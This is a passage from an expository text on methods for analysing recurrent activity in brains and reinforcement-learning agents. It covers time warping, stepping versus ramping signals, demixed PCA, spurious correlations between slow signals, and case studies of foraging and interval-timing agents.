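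Steinemann and colleagues attribute part of the flattening in their average curves to this kind of dropout. In plots aligned to motion onset, they cut each trial off 100 milliseconds before the eye movement to keep movement-related activity out of the averages. For a later analysis, they kept only trials with reaction times of at least 670 milliseconds. This removed 17% of the eligible trials but meant that none of the remaining trials ended during the period of interest. The drawback is that long trials may be unusual. An analyst can check for this by plotting short, medium and long visits separately, and should always show how many visits contribute at each offset.

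Time warping instead stretches or compresses every visit to a common length. Kobak and colleagues did this for rats that set their own pace in an odour task, and found similar results with alignment methods that did not stretch time. Williams and colleagues fit the warping to the activity itself. Their method estimates a template of the typical response and a warping function for each trial by minimising the squared difference between the warped template and the recording. The simplest version only shifts the template, a linear version also stretches it uniformly, and more flexible versions stretch some parts more than others.

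On simulated data in which the trials differed only by a shift in time, shift-only warping recovered the true template, while fully flexible warping matched noise across trials and produced a distorted template. Williams and colleagues therefore compare complex warping with simple warping and penalise large warps. In rat motor cortex, their method revealed a rhythm of about 7 cycles per second that was not locked to any behaviour they had measured.

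Warping also changes the slopes of the score traces. If the score increases by a fixed amount per step, stretching a 10-step visit and a 20-step visit to the same length makes the 20-step trace twice as steep. If the score instead tracks the fraction of the visit completed, the two traces overlap only after stretching. Plotting the traces with and without warping distinguishes these cases.

### Ramps made of steps

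A gradual rise in an average score may mean that the agent is accumulating something, such as evidence or time, or that the score jumps abruptly at different moments in different visits. In a simulation of ten visits, for example, the score jumps once from 0 to 1, at step 1 in the first visit, step 2 in the second, and so on up to step 10, so the average rises gradually.

| Time step | Visits that have jumped | Average score | Variance across visits |
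|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The average is a straight ramp, although no visit contains an intermediate value, because the average at each step equals the share of visits that have already jumped. If the jumps all came within the first five steps, the ramp would be twice as steep, so even a slope that depends on the strength of the evidence doesn't rule out jumps. The variance is more helpful. Here it peaks halfway and returns to zero, whereas identical ramps would have no variance, and the variance of a randomly drifting score would keep growing.

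In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) argued that the well-known ramps in LIP might come from averaging trials in which the firing rate jumps at different times. They fitted two models to the spikes of 40 neurons. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts noisily until it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, it jumps once, to a high or a low rate. The stepping model fitted 31 of the neurons better, and the evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. When the researchers aligned each trial to its inferred jump, the average firing rate was flat on both sides, though they noted that such plots do not rule out ramping. Aligning noisy ramps to their largest rises also produces a jump in the average.

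Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) disputed the stepping account in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*. They argued that if the jumps marked the end of the decision, they should be obvious in recordings aligned to the eye movement when monkeys choose when to respond, but those recordings show ramps. In another experiment, in which the evidence arrived as a sequence of shapes, the neurons changed their firing by a graded amount after each shape. They also considered the model comparison biased, because the jump could occur at any time in the stepping model, while the ramp had to start at a fixed time in the ramping model. They estimated that the monkeys used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of the evidence, in trials of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds.

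Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* that these points concerned extrapolations they had not made. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) then proposed ramping models with a lower limit on the firing rate. Latimer, Huk and Pillow fitted one of these models in *No cause for pause*, and each account fit about half of the neurons better. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* found the same ambiguity in dopamine signals, with about half of single trials classified each way, but concluded from other evidence that the signals ramp.

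Researchers have since been able to follow a single decision, without averaging over trials, by recording many neurons at once. The single-trial signals that Steinemann and colleagues extracted wander up and down. Their variance grows with time, and the correlations between early and late moments closely match those of a random drift. This is good evidence against a single jump in the population signal. It is weaker evidence against jumps in individual neurons, because a population can ramp within one trial while each neuron jumps at its own moment, as Latimer and colleagues pointed out in 2015.

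It is much easier to tell whether a score climbs gradually within a visit when studying agents, because the analyst can plot the score for a single visit. But the score is a weighted sum of units, so ten units that switch on abruptly, one after another, can make it climb gradually in every visit. Plotting the activity of the units with the largest loadings shows whether they also climb gradually.

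### Quantiles, regression and decoding

The simplest way to relate a score to a task variable is to sort the events into equal groups by the variable's value and plot the average score for each group. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* divides trials into six groups by reaction time and finds steeper ramps in LIP when monkeys respond faster. Grouping requires no assumption about the shape of the relation, but the groups may differ in other ways. For example, visits with a high reward may come mostly from early in the episode.

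Regression can include several variables at once. At each offset τ, the analyst fits

s_k(τ) = b_0(τ) + b_1(τ) y_k + b_2(τ) z_k + error,

where y_k and z_k are two task variables for event k, such as the last reward and the distance travelled. The coefficient b_1(τ) estimates how much the score changes when y increases by one unit and z stays the same. A plot of b_1 against τ shows when the relation appears and how long it lasts.

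With 60 offsets, five components and three variables, this procedure runs 900 tests, of which about 45 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Dividing the threshold by 900 (the Bonferroni correction) guards against this, but is stricter than necessary because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. A better method is to shuffle the values of the task variables among comparable episodes, repeat all 900 tests, and record only the largest test statistic. After 1,000 shuffles, the analyst accepts the original results that exceed 95% of these maxima.

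Decoding does the reverse, using the scores to predict the variable in held-out episodes. Comparing a decoder that uses a few components with one that uses the whole layer shows how much information about the variable the discarded components hold.

Decoders can also show whether the relevant direction changes over time. Steinemann and colleagues trained one to predict the monkey's choice from activity 450 milliseconds after the dots appeared. It was nearly as accurate at other moments between 300 and 500 milliseconds as decoders trained for those moments, so a single direction carried most of the information throughout that period. If a decoder trained on activity soon after an agent arrives at a patch fails later in the visit, the information has either disappeared or moved to other directions.

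Decoding a variable from activity along a direction does not establish that the direction should be named after that variable. Steinemann and colleagues trained another decoder only to predict when the monkey was about to look at one of the targets. It also predicted which target the monkey would choose, almost as well as the decoder trained on choices. Someone who had fitted only this decoder might have called its direction a timing signal.

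Loadings can also mislead about which neurons predict behavior. In the same recordings, 9% to 21% of the neurons responded to one of the targets, and the unweighted average of their activity predicted choices and reaction times about as well as the first component. Yet these neurons did not stand out by their loadings, and the researchers could identify them only through a separate task.

### Targeted dimensionality reduction and demixed PCA

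With PCA, the analyst finds directions first and then looks for variables that match them, whereas targeted dimensionality reduction starts from the variables. The analyst regresses each unit's activity on the task variables and uses the coefficients for one variable, one per unit, as that variable's direction. In a network of two units, if activity rises by 3 in one and 4 in the other when reward increases by 1, the reward direction is (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1.

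Kobak and colleagues compared this method with PCA on 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. The two targeted components, one for the first vibration and one for the decision, explained less than a quarter of the variance, whereas the first six principal components explained 69%. The targeted components also did not fully separate the two variables.

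Kobak and colleagues propose demixed PCA as a way to keep most of the variance while also separating the task variables. The method first splits each unit's activity into parts by averaging. Suppose a unit's average activity at two successive times is 1 and then 3 after stimulus A, and 3 and then 9 after stimulus B. The overall mean is 4. The averages over stimuli are 2 and 6, so the part that depends only on time is -2 and then +2. Subtracting the overall mean and the time part leaves -1 and -3 for A, and +1 and +3 for B. This is the stimulus part, which includes how the effect of the stimulus changes over time.

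With both a stimulus and a decision, the centred data split into five parts:

X = X_time + X_stimulus + X_decision + X_interaction + X_noise.

Here X has one row per unit, the transpose of the matrix used earlier. In this notation, ordinary PCA looks for a matrix D that minimises ‖X - DᵀDX‖², the squared error after compressing the data with D and rebuilding them with its transpose. Demixed PCA instead minimises

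Σ_φ ‖X_φ - F_φ D_φ X‖²,

where φ runs over every part except the noise. For each part, D_φ compresses the full activity into a few components and F_φ rebuilds only that part from them. A stimulus component therefore has to predict the stimulus averages from activity that also contains everything else, which forces it to ignore time and decision as far as it can. Using separate matrices for compression and rebuilding allows the best direction for reading out a variable to differ from the direction in which that variable moves the activity. The solution needs no iterative search, because each term is a standard regression problem.

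In the vibration task, the demixed components explained almost as much variance as the same number of principal components. Across four sets of recordings from monkeys and rats, components that followed the same time course in every condition accounted for 65–90% of the variance that was not noise. If agents are similar, their leading principal components may mostly reflect activity that is the same whatever the stimulus or choice. A large response to an event would then reveal little about how the agent represents the variables that differ between trials.

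The labels still depend on the analyst's list of variables. In a task with two squares shown one after the other, demixed PCA found strong interaction components that reflected the position of the second square. That position was not on the list, but the first square and the correct answer together determined it. The method also needs data for every combination of conditions. Rats in one odour task almost never made mistakes with pure odours, so Kobak and colleagues had to leave those trials out of the fit. A well-trained agent would leave similar gaps in the data. Demixed PCA can also overfit because it fits its components to labels, so they need testing on held-out episodes, as a decoder does.

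### False correlations between slow signals

The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes how the neuroscientist Guido Meijer satirized a common error in 2021 by reporting that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Two unrelated signals that both change slowly will often rise or fall together for long stretches, and ordinary tests treat every time point as independent evidence.

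Slowly changing signals can show large correlations by chance. Suppose two independent signals keep fractions a and b of their deviations from the mean at each time step. For testing their correlation, n steps are equivalent to about n(1 - ab)/(1 + ab) independent ones. If a and b are both 0.95, 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 51, and chance correlations of 0.14 are typical instead of 0.03. Recurrent activity often changes at least this slowly, and so do variables such as reward rate and position.

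Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, used this problem to challenge a widely accepted finding. An action value is an estimate of the reward to expect from an action. In a common model, the value of the chosen action changes after each trial by

Q ← Q + α(R - Q),

where R is the reward and α is a learning rate, such as 0.1. Many studies had reported neurons that track action values in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is involved in learning from reward. The usual evidence was that a neuron's firing correlated significantly with the value of exactly one of two actions.

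Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk and were unrelated to the task. The test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, compared with about 10% expected by chance. It classified the same percentage of simulated neurons that did track an action value. It made similar errors on real recordings paired with values from unrelated simulated sessions, where 36% of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and 23% in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats passed. Longer experiments would not help, because the proportion of false positives for random walks grows with the number of trials.

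Cross-validation within a session does not solve the problem either, because slow trends that happen to match in the training data usually continue into the test data. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) simulated ten drifting neurons, which appeared to predict an unrelated variable in every session when the held-out trials were chosen at random. When the held-out trials formed continuous blocks, the neurons still appeared to predict the variable in 54% of sessions if it switched between two values and in 92% if it drifted.

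Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose comparing each neuron's activity with action values from other sessions. A neuron that tracks action values should match those from its own session better than those from other sessions. When they applied this test to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. The test detected 29% of the simulated neurons that truly tracked a value, compared with 42% for the usual test, but this loss of sensitivity is much too small to explain the fall.

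In reply, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed their recordings from rats in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. They used four null models, two that substituted behaviour and two that substituted neural activity. Action-value signals survived in most of the brain areas they tested. Comparison with other sessions gave the lowest counts, but these still exceeded chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

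Shin and colleagues argue that this comparison can be too strict. Their sessions all had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better option switched sides at every block. Values from different sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together, or in opposition, so a neuron that tracked the values in its own session would also match the values from other sessions. They prefer null models that randomise the timing of fluctuations in neural activity while preserving their strength at each frequency. Harris, however, found that this kind of randomisation produced many false positives. The results probably differ because the test data differ. The artificial neurons that Shin and colleagues used lose about 90% of any deviation within ten trials, while those in Harris's simulations drift over the whole session.

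The comparison between sessions is more likely to miss a real signal than to produce a false one, so the results from the areas that pass it are the best evidence in the reply. They make it likely that some neurons in the striatum carry information related to action values. They do not validate the earlier findings from the recordings that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed, because those recordings came from different experiments.

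### Swapping episodes as a null model

Researchers who study agents can use this comparison more easily than neuroscientists can, because they can run as many independent episodes as they like with the same frozen network. Let s_i be the score over episode i, y_i the task variable, and ρ their correlation. The test statistic is

V = Σ_i ρ(s_i, y_i).

The analyst then pairs each score with the variable from another episode, chosen by a random permutation π, and recalculates

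V_π = Σ_i ρ(s_i, y_π(i)).

The p-value is the share of permutations for which V_π is at least as large as V. Five episodes allow 120 permutations, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. Ten episodes allow more than three million, and a random sample of them is enough. The episodes must have equal lengths, so *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* truncates every session to the length of the shortest.

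Each episode should start from a reset recurrent state and a new random seed so that the episodes are independent. If the episodes come from different versions of the task, such as short and long distances between patches, the analyst should swap them only within a version. Otherwise a constant difference between versions could look like a moment-to-moment relation.

Swapping is also useful when testing a decoder on held-out episodes. Suppose the decoder's predictions correlate at 0.60 with the reward rate in those episodes and at 0.55 with the reward rate from other, swapped episodes. Most of the apparent success then comes from a pattern over time that both signals follow in every episode, such as a steady decline. Held-out testing alone would not reveal this, because the held-out episodes contain the same decline.

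For the same reason, the test cannot detect a relation between a component and time since the start of the episode. This variable takes the same values in every episode, so swapping it between episodes changes nothing, and even a component that tracks it perfectly will fail the test. The analyst needs a time variable that differs between episodes, such as time since a randomly timed event.

When the simulator sets a variable at random, the analyst can use an even better null model by drawing many new sequences of the variable from the same random process. The test is whether the score matches the real sequence better than it matches the new ones. Harris found this to be the most reliable of the methods he tested. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, a large mouse study, uses it for the side on which a stimulus appears, and uses different null models for variables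 that depend on behaviour.

This works for a wind direction that the simulator draws in advance, but not directly for the odour an agent smells, because that depends on where the agent has flown. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, describe exact tests for stimuli that depend on earlier actions.

### Variables that change together

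A score can really be related to a variable and still represent something else. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each action directly, without calculating action values. Neurons that tracked this probability still correlated with action values, and the usual test classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. Because the neurons were noisy, many correlated significantly with one action value but fell just short of significance for the other, which the test treated as no relation.

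Testing whether a neuron's activity correlates with both the sum Q_1 + Q_2 and the difference Q_1 - Q_2 can help distinguish neurons that represent action values from those that represent choice probability. The covariance between the sum and the difference equals the variance of Q_1 minus the variance of Q_2, so they are uncorrelated when the variances are equal. Choice probability depends only on the difference, while a single action value contributes to both. In a simulated experiment that mixed the reward conditions randomly from trial to trial, 32% of action-value neurons correlated with both the sum and the difference, compared with 5% of neurons that tracked choice probability.

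In their recordings, Shin and colleagues found that most neurons that tracked action values also tracked the sum of those values, their difference, or both. In every area, fewer than a quarter of the action-value neurons responded to an action value alone.

In an agent's task, time, reward, position and movement often change together, as time and reward do in a foraging patch. Including all four variables in one regression does little to separate their effects. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 - 0.95²), or about ten times, what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Harris adds that when signals change slowly, it is much harder to test whether two of them are related beyond what a third variable explains than to test whether they are related at all.

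It is more effective to record new episodes in which the variables no longer vary together, keeping the trained weights fixed and changing only the task.

| Variables that usually change together | Altered test episodes |
|---|---|
| Time in the patch and current reward | Start some patches with less reward, or keep the reward constant |
| Elapsed time and position | Start the agent in different places, or hold it still for a while |
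| Position and movement | Have the simulator carry the agent while it takes no action |
| Reward and the action that earns it | Deliver some rewards at random times |

Suppose reward falls by 10% at each step and patches start with either 10 or 5 units. A rich patch then takes about seven steps to fall to 5. If a score tracks time since arrival, its traces in rich and poor patches coincide when aligned to arrival. If it tracks current reward, the poor-patch trace matches the rich-patch trace from about the seventh step onward. A score that depends on both will fit neither prediction, and a regression on these episodes can estimate how much each contributes.

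The researcher can also replay a recorded sequence of inputs to the network and change only one of them, for instance by removing a single reward. Any difference in the score then comes from that change. If the task itself were altered, the agent might behave differently, which would also change its position and movement.

Altered episodes may put the network in situations that did not occur in training. For example, an agent that has never been carried may respond to the mismatch between its actions and what it sees rather than to its position. Small alterations within the range of training are safer but separate the variables less completely. If the score changes in proportion to the size of the alteration, a reaction to unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation.

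## A case study of a foraging agent

The foraging agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained suit these methods well, because theory gives the best time to leave a patch and neuroscientists have recorded neural activity in monkeys making a similar decision. In one agent, Wispinski and colleagues found a principal component that rises faster before early departures. They compare it to a decision variable, an internal quantity that triggers a choice when it reaches a threshold.

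### The task and the best time to leave

The agent moves around a flat world 32 metres square that contains two hemispherical patches, each 4 metres across. After n steps in a patch, the reward per step is

r(n) = (1/30) × exp(-0.01n),

which halves about every 69 steps. Outside the patches the agent receives nothing. As soon as it enters one patch, the other returns to its full reward. Each patch also fades from white to black in proportion to the reward left, and the agent's distance sensor reports this colour. The agent can therefore see the current reward and does not have to estimate it from memory.

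The biologist Eric Charnov worked out the best time to leave in 1976, in a result called the marginal value theorem. A forager that spends T steps in each patch and D steps on each journey earns an average reward per step of

R(T) = (reward collected in T steps) / (T + D).

One more step in the patch raises this average if the reward on that step is above the average, and lowers it if the reward is below. The forager should therefore leave when the current reward has fallen to the average for the whole environment, including the journeys. For this task, treating time as continuous, the condition becomes

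exp(0.01T) = 1 + 0.01(T + D).

If each journey takes 20 steps, the best time to leave a patch is after about 57 steps, when it still yields 56% of its initial reward. If each journey takes 80 steps, the best time is after about 105 steps, when the patch yields 35%. Gabay and Apps (2020) point out in *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience* that the theorem assumes the forager has complete information about its environment.

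### How the agents behaved

Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents for 120 million steps each, three at each of four discount rates. The discount rate sets how quickly a reward loses value with delay. During training, the distance between the patches varied from 5 to 12 metres. In tests at 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres, the agents stayed in a patch about 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre. On average, they left after 122 steps, when the patch's reward had fallen to 30% of its initial value.

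The researchers estimated the best leaving time from the average reward that each agent earned. By this standard the agents stayed 15.8 steps too long, as people and animals often do in laboratory versions of the task. Discounting makes longer stays worthwhile, because the reward for leaving comes only after a journey. When the researchers allowed for this by simulating the choice between leaving at once and staying one more step, the average error fell to 0.9 steps, which did not differ significantly from zero. However, this average combines errors in opposite directions, because even after the correction the agents stayed too long at 6 and 8 metres and left too early at 12.

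Leaving a patch at about the right time does not show how an agent decides to leave. These agents are model-free, meaning they learn which actions earn reward without learning to predict how the environment will respond. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that agents that learn to make such predictions also leave patches in line with the marginal value theorem.

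### Accumulating evidence to a threshold

Davidson and El Hady (2019), in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*, describe one way a forager could decide. Its decision variable x starts at 0 when it enters a patch and then changes according to

τ dx = (α - r(t)) dt + σ dW.

Here α is a constant drift, r(t) is the current reward, τ sets how fast x changes, and σ dW adds random noise. The forager leaves when x reaches a threshold. If α equals the initial reward, x rises slowly at first and then faster as the patch runs down. A faster rise in x or a lower threshold makes the forager leave sooner.

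Recordings from monkeys fit this kind of account. In *Neuronal basis of sequential foraging decisions in a patchy environment*, Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2011) recorded neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area associated with monitoring rewards. The monkeys looked at one shape to stay in a "patch" and receive juice, or at another to leave and wait out a travel delay. The amount of juice shrank each time they chose to stay. The neurons fired at each decision to stay, and their responses grew during the visit. For a given travel time, firing rose faster before earlier departures but reached the same level by the time the monkey left. Longer travel times slowed the rise and raised the level at which the monkey left.

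### The second principal component

Wispinski and colleagues looked for the same patterns in the LSTM layer of one trained agent. They ran the agent for 30 episodes at each of the four distances and extracted 3,790 visits, each lasting from the agent's first entry into a fresh patch until it first left. They divided the visits at each distance into quartiles by leaving time and pooled the matching quartiles, so each group contained equal numbers of visits from every distance.

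They aligned the activity separately to entry and to exit. At each step they regressed the change in activity since the previous step on the visit's quartile. A negative coefficient means activity rises faster in visits that end sooner. Each alignment covered 40 steps inside the patch and 10 outside, so the Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001.

In the researchers' example LSTM unit, the coefficient was significantly negative for 19 consecutive steps after entry. The second principal component, which explained 14% of the variance, showed the same relation for 15 consecutive steps. The relation in the example unit was reliable but weak. At step 20, the correlation between the unit's slope and the quartile was -0.12, so the quartile accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in slope between visits.

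The regression treats every visit as independent, although each of the 120 episodes contributes about 32 visits. If only the episodes were independent, the correlation of -0.12 would not be significant. Resampling whole episodes would show how much this assumption affects the result.

The researchers then compared the four distances between patches. The component's score changed more from entry to exit when the patches were farther apart (correlation 0.16), but the average slope over the 15 significant steps did not change significantly with distance (correlation -0.025, p = 0.13). The researchers interpret this as a threshold that rises with distance while the rate of accumulation stays the same.

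| Comparison | Monkey neurons | Agent's second component |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier departures, same journey | Faster rise | Faster rise for 15 steps |
| Level at departure, same journey | Same for early and late departures | Differs between quartiles |
| Effect of longer journeys on the rise | Slower | No significant change |
| Effect of longer journeys on the level | Higher threshold | Larger change from entry to exit |

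### Does the component reach a threshold?

The most serious mismatch is in the level at departure. Wispinski and colleagues write that the average traces appear to converge just before exit, but their appendix reports a large difference between the quartiles at the exit step. An analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, gave F(3, 3775) = 320.79, which implies that quartile accounts for about 20% of the variance in exit level. Every pair of quartiles differed significantly except the two latest. For the example unit, F was only 7.15, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variance, so this unit fits a fixed threshold much better than the component does.

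The component's score at exit does not behave like a quantity that triggers departure at a fixed level, but the agent could still be accumulating evidence. The component might combine a decision variable with another signal, such as elapsed time, and its level at exit would then vary even if the decision variable always reached the same threshold. The decision to leave also comes some time before the agent crosses the edge of the patch, because its movements have inertia and it may have up to several metres to cover. Aligning the recordings to the start of the movement out of the patch would give a fairer test.

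The larger change at greater distances is also weak evidence for a threshold. Visits are longer when the patches are farther apart, so the score of a simple clock, which rises by the same amount at every step, would change more between entry and exit too.

A better test would compare visits that have lasted equally long. At step 60, for example, the analyst could take all the visits still in progress at one distance and check whether those with higher scores end within the next few steps. A component that only tracked elapsed time would have the same score in all of these visits, so it could not predict which would end first.

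### A component chosen because it fits

Wispinski and colleagues picked the second component because it resembled the monkey data, so the number of components they examined matters. Their Bonferroni correction covers the 50 time steps but not the choice among components. The arbitrary sign of a component also makes a match more likely, because a component that falls faster before early departures becomes a match when the analyst flips it. If each component had a 20% chance of matching for reasons unrelated to the decision, the chance of at least one match would be 49% among three components and 89% among ten.

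The main risk is probably that a component matches because of something else that differs between short and long visits, such as how the agent moves. New episodes alone could not expose this error, because the match would reappear in every new recording of the same task. Random noise is probably a smaller concern. At step 20, the p-value for the example unit was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which would remain significant after correction for all 256 units and all 50 steps if the visits were independent.

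The evidence would be more convincing if the researcher chose the component in one agent and wrote down the predictions before examining others. The researcher could then identify the corresponding component in each new agent from its average time course alone, without using leaving times, and test whether it rises faster before early departures. Wispinski and colleagues say that their results were consistent with several other agents they investigated, but they give no figures for those agents. Consistency across agents makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one network, but it doesn't count against a cause that the agents share, such as movement.

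The behavioural tests and the internal analysis also used different agents. The 12 agents in the behavioural tests had sensors that covered 90 degrees in front of them, while the agents in the internal analysis could sense in all directions. The agent with 3,790 visits also switched patches much more often, entering a fresh patch about once every 114 steps, whereas a visit and a journey together took the 12 agents about 179 steps on average. The finding that the 12 agents were nearly optimal on average may therefore not apply to it.

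Wispinski and colleagues report that the difference in sensors did not substantially affect behaviour. But *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) found that in another foraging task, restricting agents to a forward view changed their behaviour in major ways that their final performance did not reveal.

### What else the component could track

In a fresh patch, the number of steps since entry determines both the reward and the colour. Because the reward decays exponentially, the total reward collected so far is a linear function of the current reward, so recordings of ordinary visits to fresh patches cannot separate the two.

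These variables could explain why the score rises during a visit, but not why it rises faster in some visits than in others. Twenty steps after entry, the elapsed time, reward and colour are the same in every visit. A trained LSTM adds no noise, so any difference in slope must come from the agent's other inputs or from activity left over from earlier in the episode.

A component that tracks the agent's position or movement could rise faster before early departures without contributing to the decision to leave. An agent that enters near the edge of a patch, or moves quickly through it, may leave sooner. Its sensor readings also change faster, and the LSTM receives these readings along with the agent's previous action.

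Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity in animals. *Accumulation of neural state transitions in dorsomedial striatum predicts patch foraging decisions* reports that neurons in the mouse striatum change their activity in steps, and that the mouse leaves a patch once enough of them have switched. Reviewers asked whether this signal sets when the mouse decides to leave or is more closely related to starting the movement.

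The agent has little reason to accumulate evidence in this task. Davidson and El Hady show that when rewards are continuous, a forager can follow the marginal value theorem by comparing the current reward with the average. Accumulation helps when rewards arrive unpredictably, because a single observation is then a poor guide to how much is left. This agent receives a reward at every step in a patch and can see the patch's colour. It needs an estimate of the rewards available elsewhere, but it could compare that estimate with the current reward afresh at each step. Wispinski and colleagues caution that animals, like the agent, may not forage by accumulating evidence.

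Experiments on rats also show that a signal can closely match a decision variable without driving the decision. Kane, James and colleagues (2022), in *Rat Anterior Cingulate Cortex Continuously Signals Decision Variables*, compared activity in this area with the variables in an accumulation model. Average activity correlated at 0.80 with the value of leaving, defined as the average reward rate across patches minus the rate in the current patch. But it correlated about as strongly with the current reward rate (-0.80) and the difficulty of the decision (0.77). The first principal component of the activity correlated most strongly with the current reward rate (0.87).

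Kane and colleagues then used drugs to inactivate the area. The rats harvested about 2.4 more times per patch, but they still stayed longer in richer patches, and the value of leaving at their last harvest was much the same as before. They also responded more slowly, which could explain the extra harvests, because slower responses lower the average reward rate and make longer stays worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the rats still followed the marginal value theorem without the area, at least in this familiar task.

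### Tests that would separate the explanations

One useful experiment would hold a patch's reward and colour constant from the moment the agent enters, at 90% of the initial reward in some visits and 70% in others. Explanations that agree in ordinary visits would then make different predictions.

| What the score tracks | Prediction for the two kinds of visit |
|---|---|
| Steps since entry | Rises at the same rate in both |
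| Current reward | Settles at a different constant level in each |
| Total reward collected | Changes faster at 90% than at 70% |
| Accumulated shortfall from the initial reward | Changes three times as fast at 70% as at 90% |

The last two rows correspond to different strategies in Davidson and El Hady's model. Setting α to zero gives a counting strategy, in which the forager leaves after collecting a set amount. If α is set to the initial reward, the forager instead accumulates the shortfall. With continuous rewards, no noise and an accurate estimate of the environment's average reward, the two strategies produce identical leaving times in ordinary patches.

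The agent's behaviour in these visits would also help show how it decides when to leave. Gabay and Apps explain that under the marginal value theorem a forager should stay as long as possible in a patch that does not deplete and yields more than the average. Both 90% and 70% are well above the 12 agents' average, which was roughly 40% of the initial reward. An agent that compares the current reward with the average should therefore stay in both kinds of patch, while one that accumulates the shortfall should eventually leave both, and leave the 70% patch sooner. As with any altered episode, it would be safer to start with smaller changes.

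A second experiment could control for movement by holding the agent still at the centre of each patch for the first 40 steps and then releasing it. Every visit at a given distance would then have the same position, reward and colour during those steps, provided that the agent also faced the same way and received the same previous action as input. If the slopes no longer differed between visits, movement probably caused the original result. If they still differed, and visits with steeper slopes still ended sooner after release, the cause would have to be activity carried over from before the agent entered the patch.

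That result would be evidence that the component is a decision variable, but the carried-over activity might influence the component and the agent's departure separately. Only an intervention that raised the component's score partway through a visit could show whether the component itself affects leaving.

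## Observations of timing and odour-tracking agents

The foraging agent could see how much reward was left in a patch, so it had little need to remember it. Timing and odour-tracking agents must keep a record of the past, because the screen does not show how much time has passed since a flash, and an agent that has flown out of an odour plume smells nothing. Researchers have used PCA to look for this record in the recurrent layer.

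### A component that counts up and down

In the interval-timing task of Deverett and colleagues, the agent first looks at a cross in the centre of the screen. It then sees two flashes, a red Ready cue and a yellow Set cue, and has to reproduce the delay between them by timing the movement of its gaze to a target. In training, the delay takes one of ten values between 10 and 100 frames, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds. The trained agent reproduced these delays almost perfectly. It also generalised to delays it had not met in training, including some outside the trained range.

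The first principal component of the cell state, averaged over trials with the same delay, counts up to the Set cue and then back down. In an idealised version, the score starts at zero, gains a at each frame before the Set cue and loses a at each frame after it. On a trial with a delay of T frames, the score u frames after the Set cue is then

s(u) = a(T - u),

which is proportional to the time left. With delays of 20 and 80 frames, the score starts falling from 20a and 80a, and in both cases it reaches zero when the agent should act. A fixed threshold predicts this pattern, which the foraging agent's second component did not show.

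Deverett and colleagues give no explained variance for the component, so it is unclear how much of the layer's activity it summarises.

Gaze position alone can't explain the component. After the Set cue, the agent's gaze moves steadily towards the target and arrives on time, so its position is perfectly correlated with the time left on trials with the same delay, but not across trials with different delays. Halfway through the wait, the gaze is halfway to the target whether the delay is 20 frames or 80, but the idealised score is 10a for the shorter delay and 40a for the longer one. At the Set cue itself, the gaze is still near the cross on every trial, yet the scores already differ.

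Another agent, however, does use its gaze to keep time. Deverett and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a feedforward layer, which has no memory, and the agent still learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the Ready cue, its gaze follows a fixed path across the screen. At the Set cue, it turns onto a second path that leads to the target, and the point where it turns determines how long it then takes to get there. The first principal component of this agent's unit activity also varied with the delay, although less simply than in the LSTM agent. A component can therefore carry information about time even in a layer without memory, because the layer gets that information from what the agent sees.

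### The frozen LSTM

Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent whose LSTM kept its random starting weights, so only the vision, policy and value networks could learn. This agent learned the task as well as the ordinary LSTM agent.

This is possible because an LSTM's gates depend on their inputs as well as their weights. The vision network can learn to send inputs that hold some forget gates close to 1, which lets those cells accumulate input over time. The policy network can then learn to use a combination of the 128 units that changes usefully with time. The agent might also keep time partly with its gaze, as the feedforward agent does. Deverett and colleagues report the frozen agent's performance but not its principal components or gaze path, so its mechanism remains unknown.

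The result limits how far the counter can be attributed to training. If the frozen agent's first component also counts, a random recurrent layer with trained inputs is enough to produce a counter. If it does not, training the recurrent weights may well have produced the counter, but an agent can perform just as well without one. Only a PCA of the frozen agent would distinguish these possibilities, because good performance is compatible with both.

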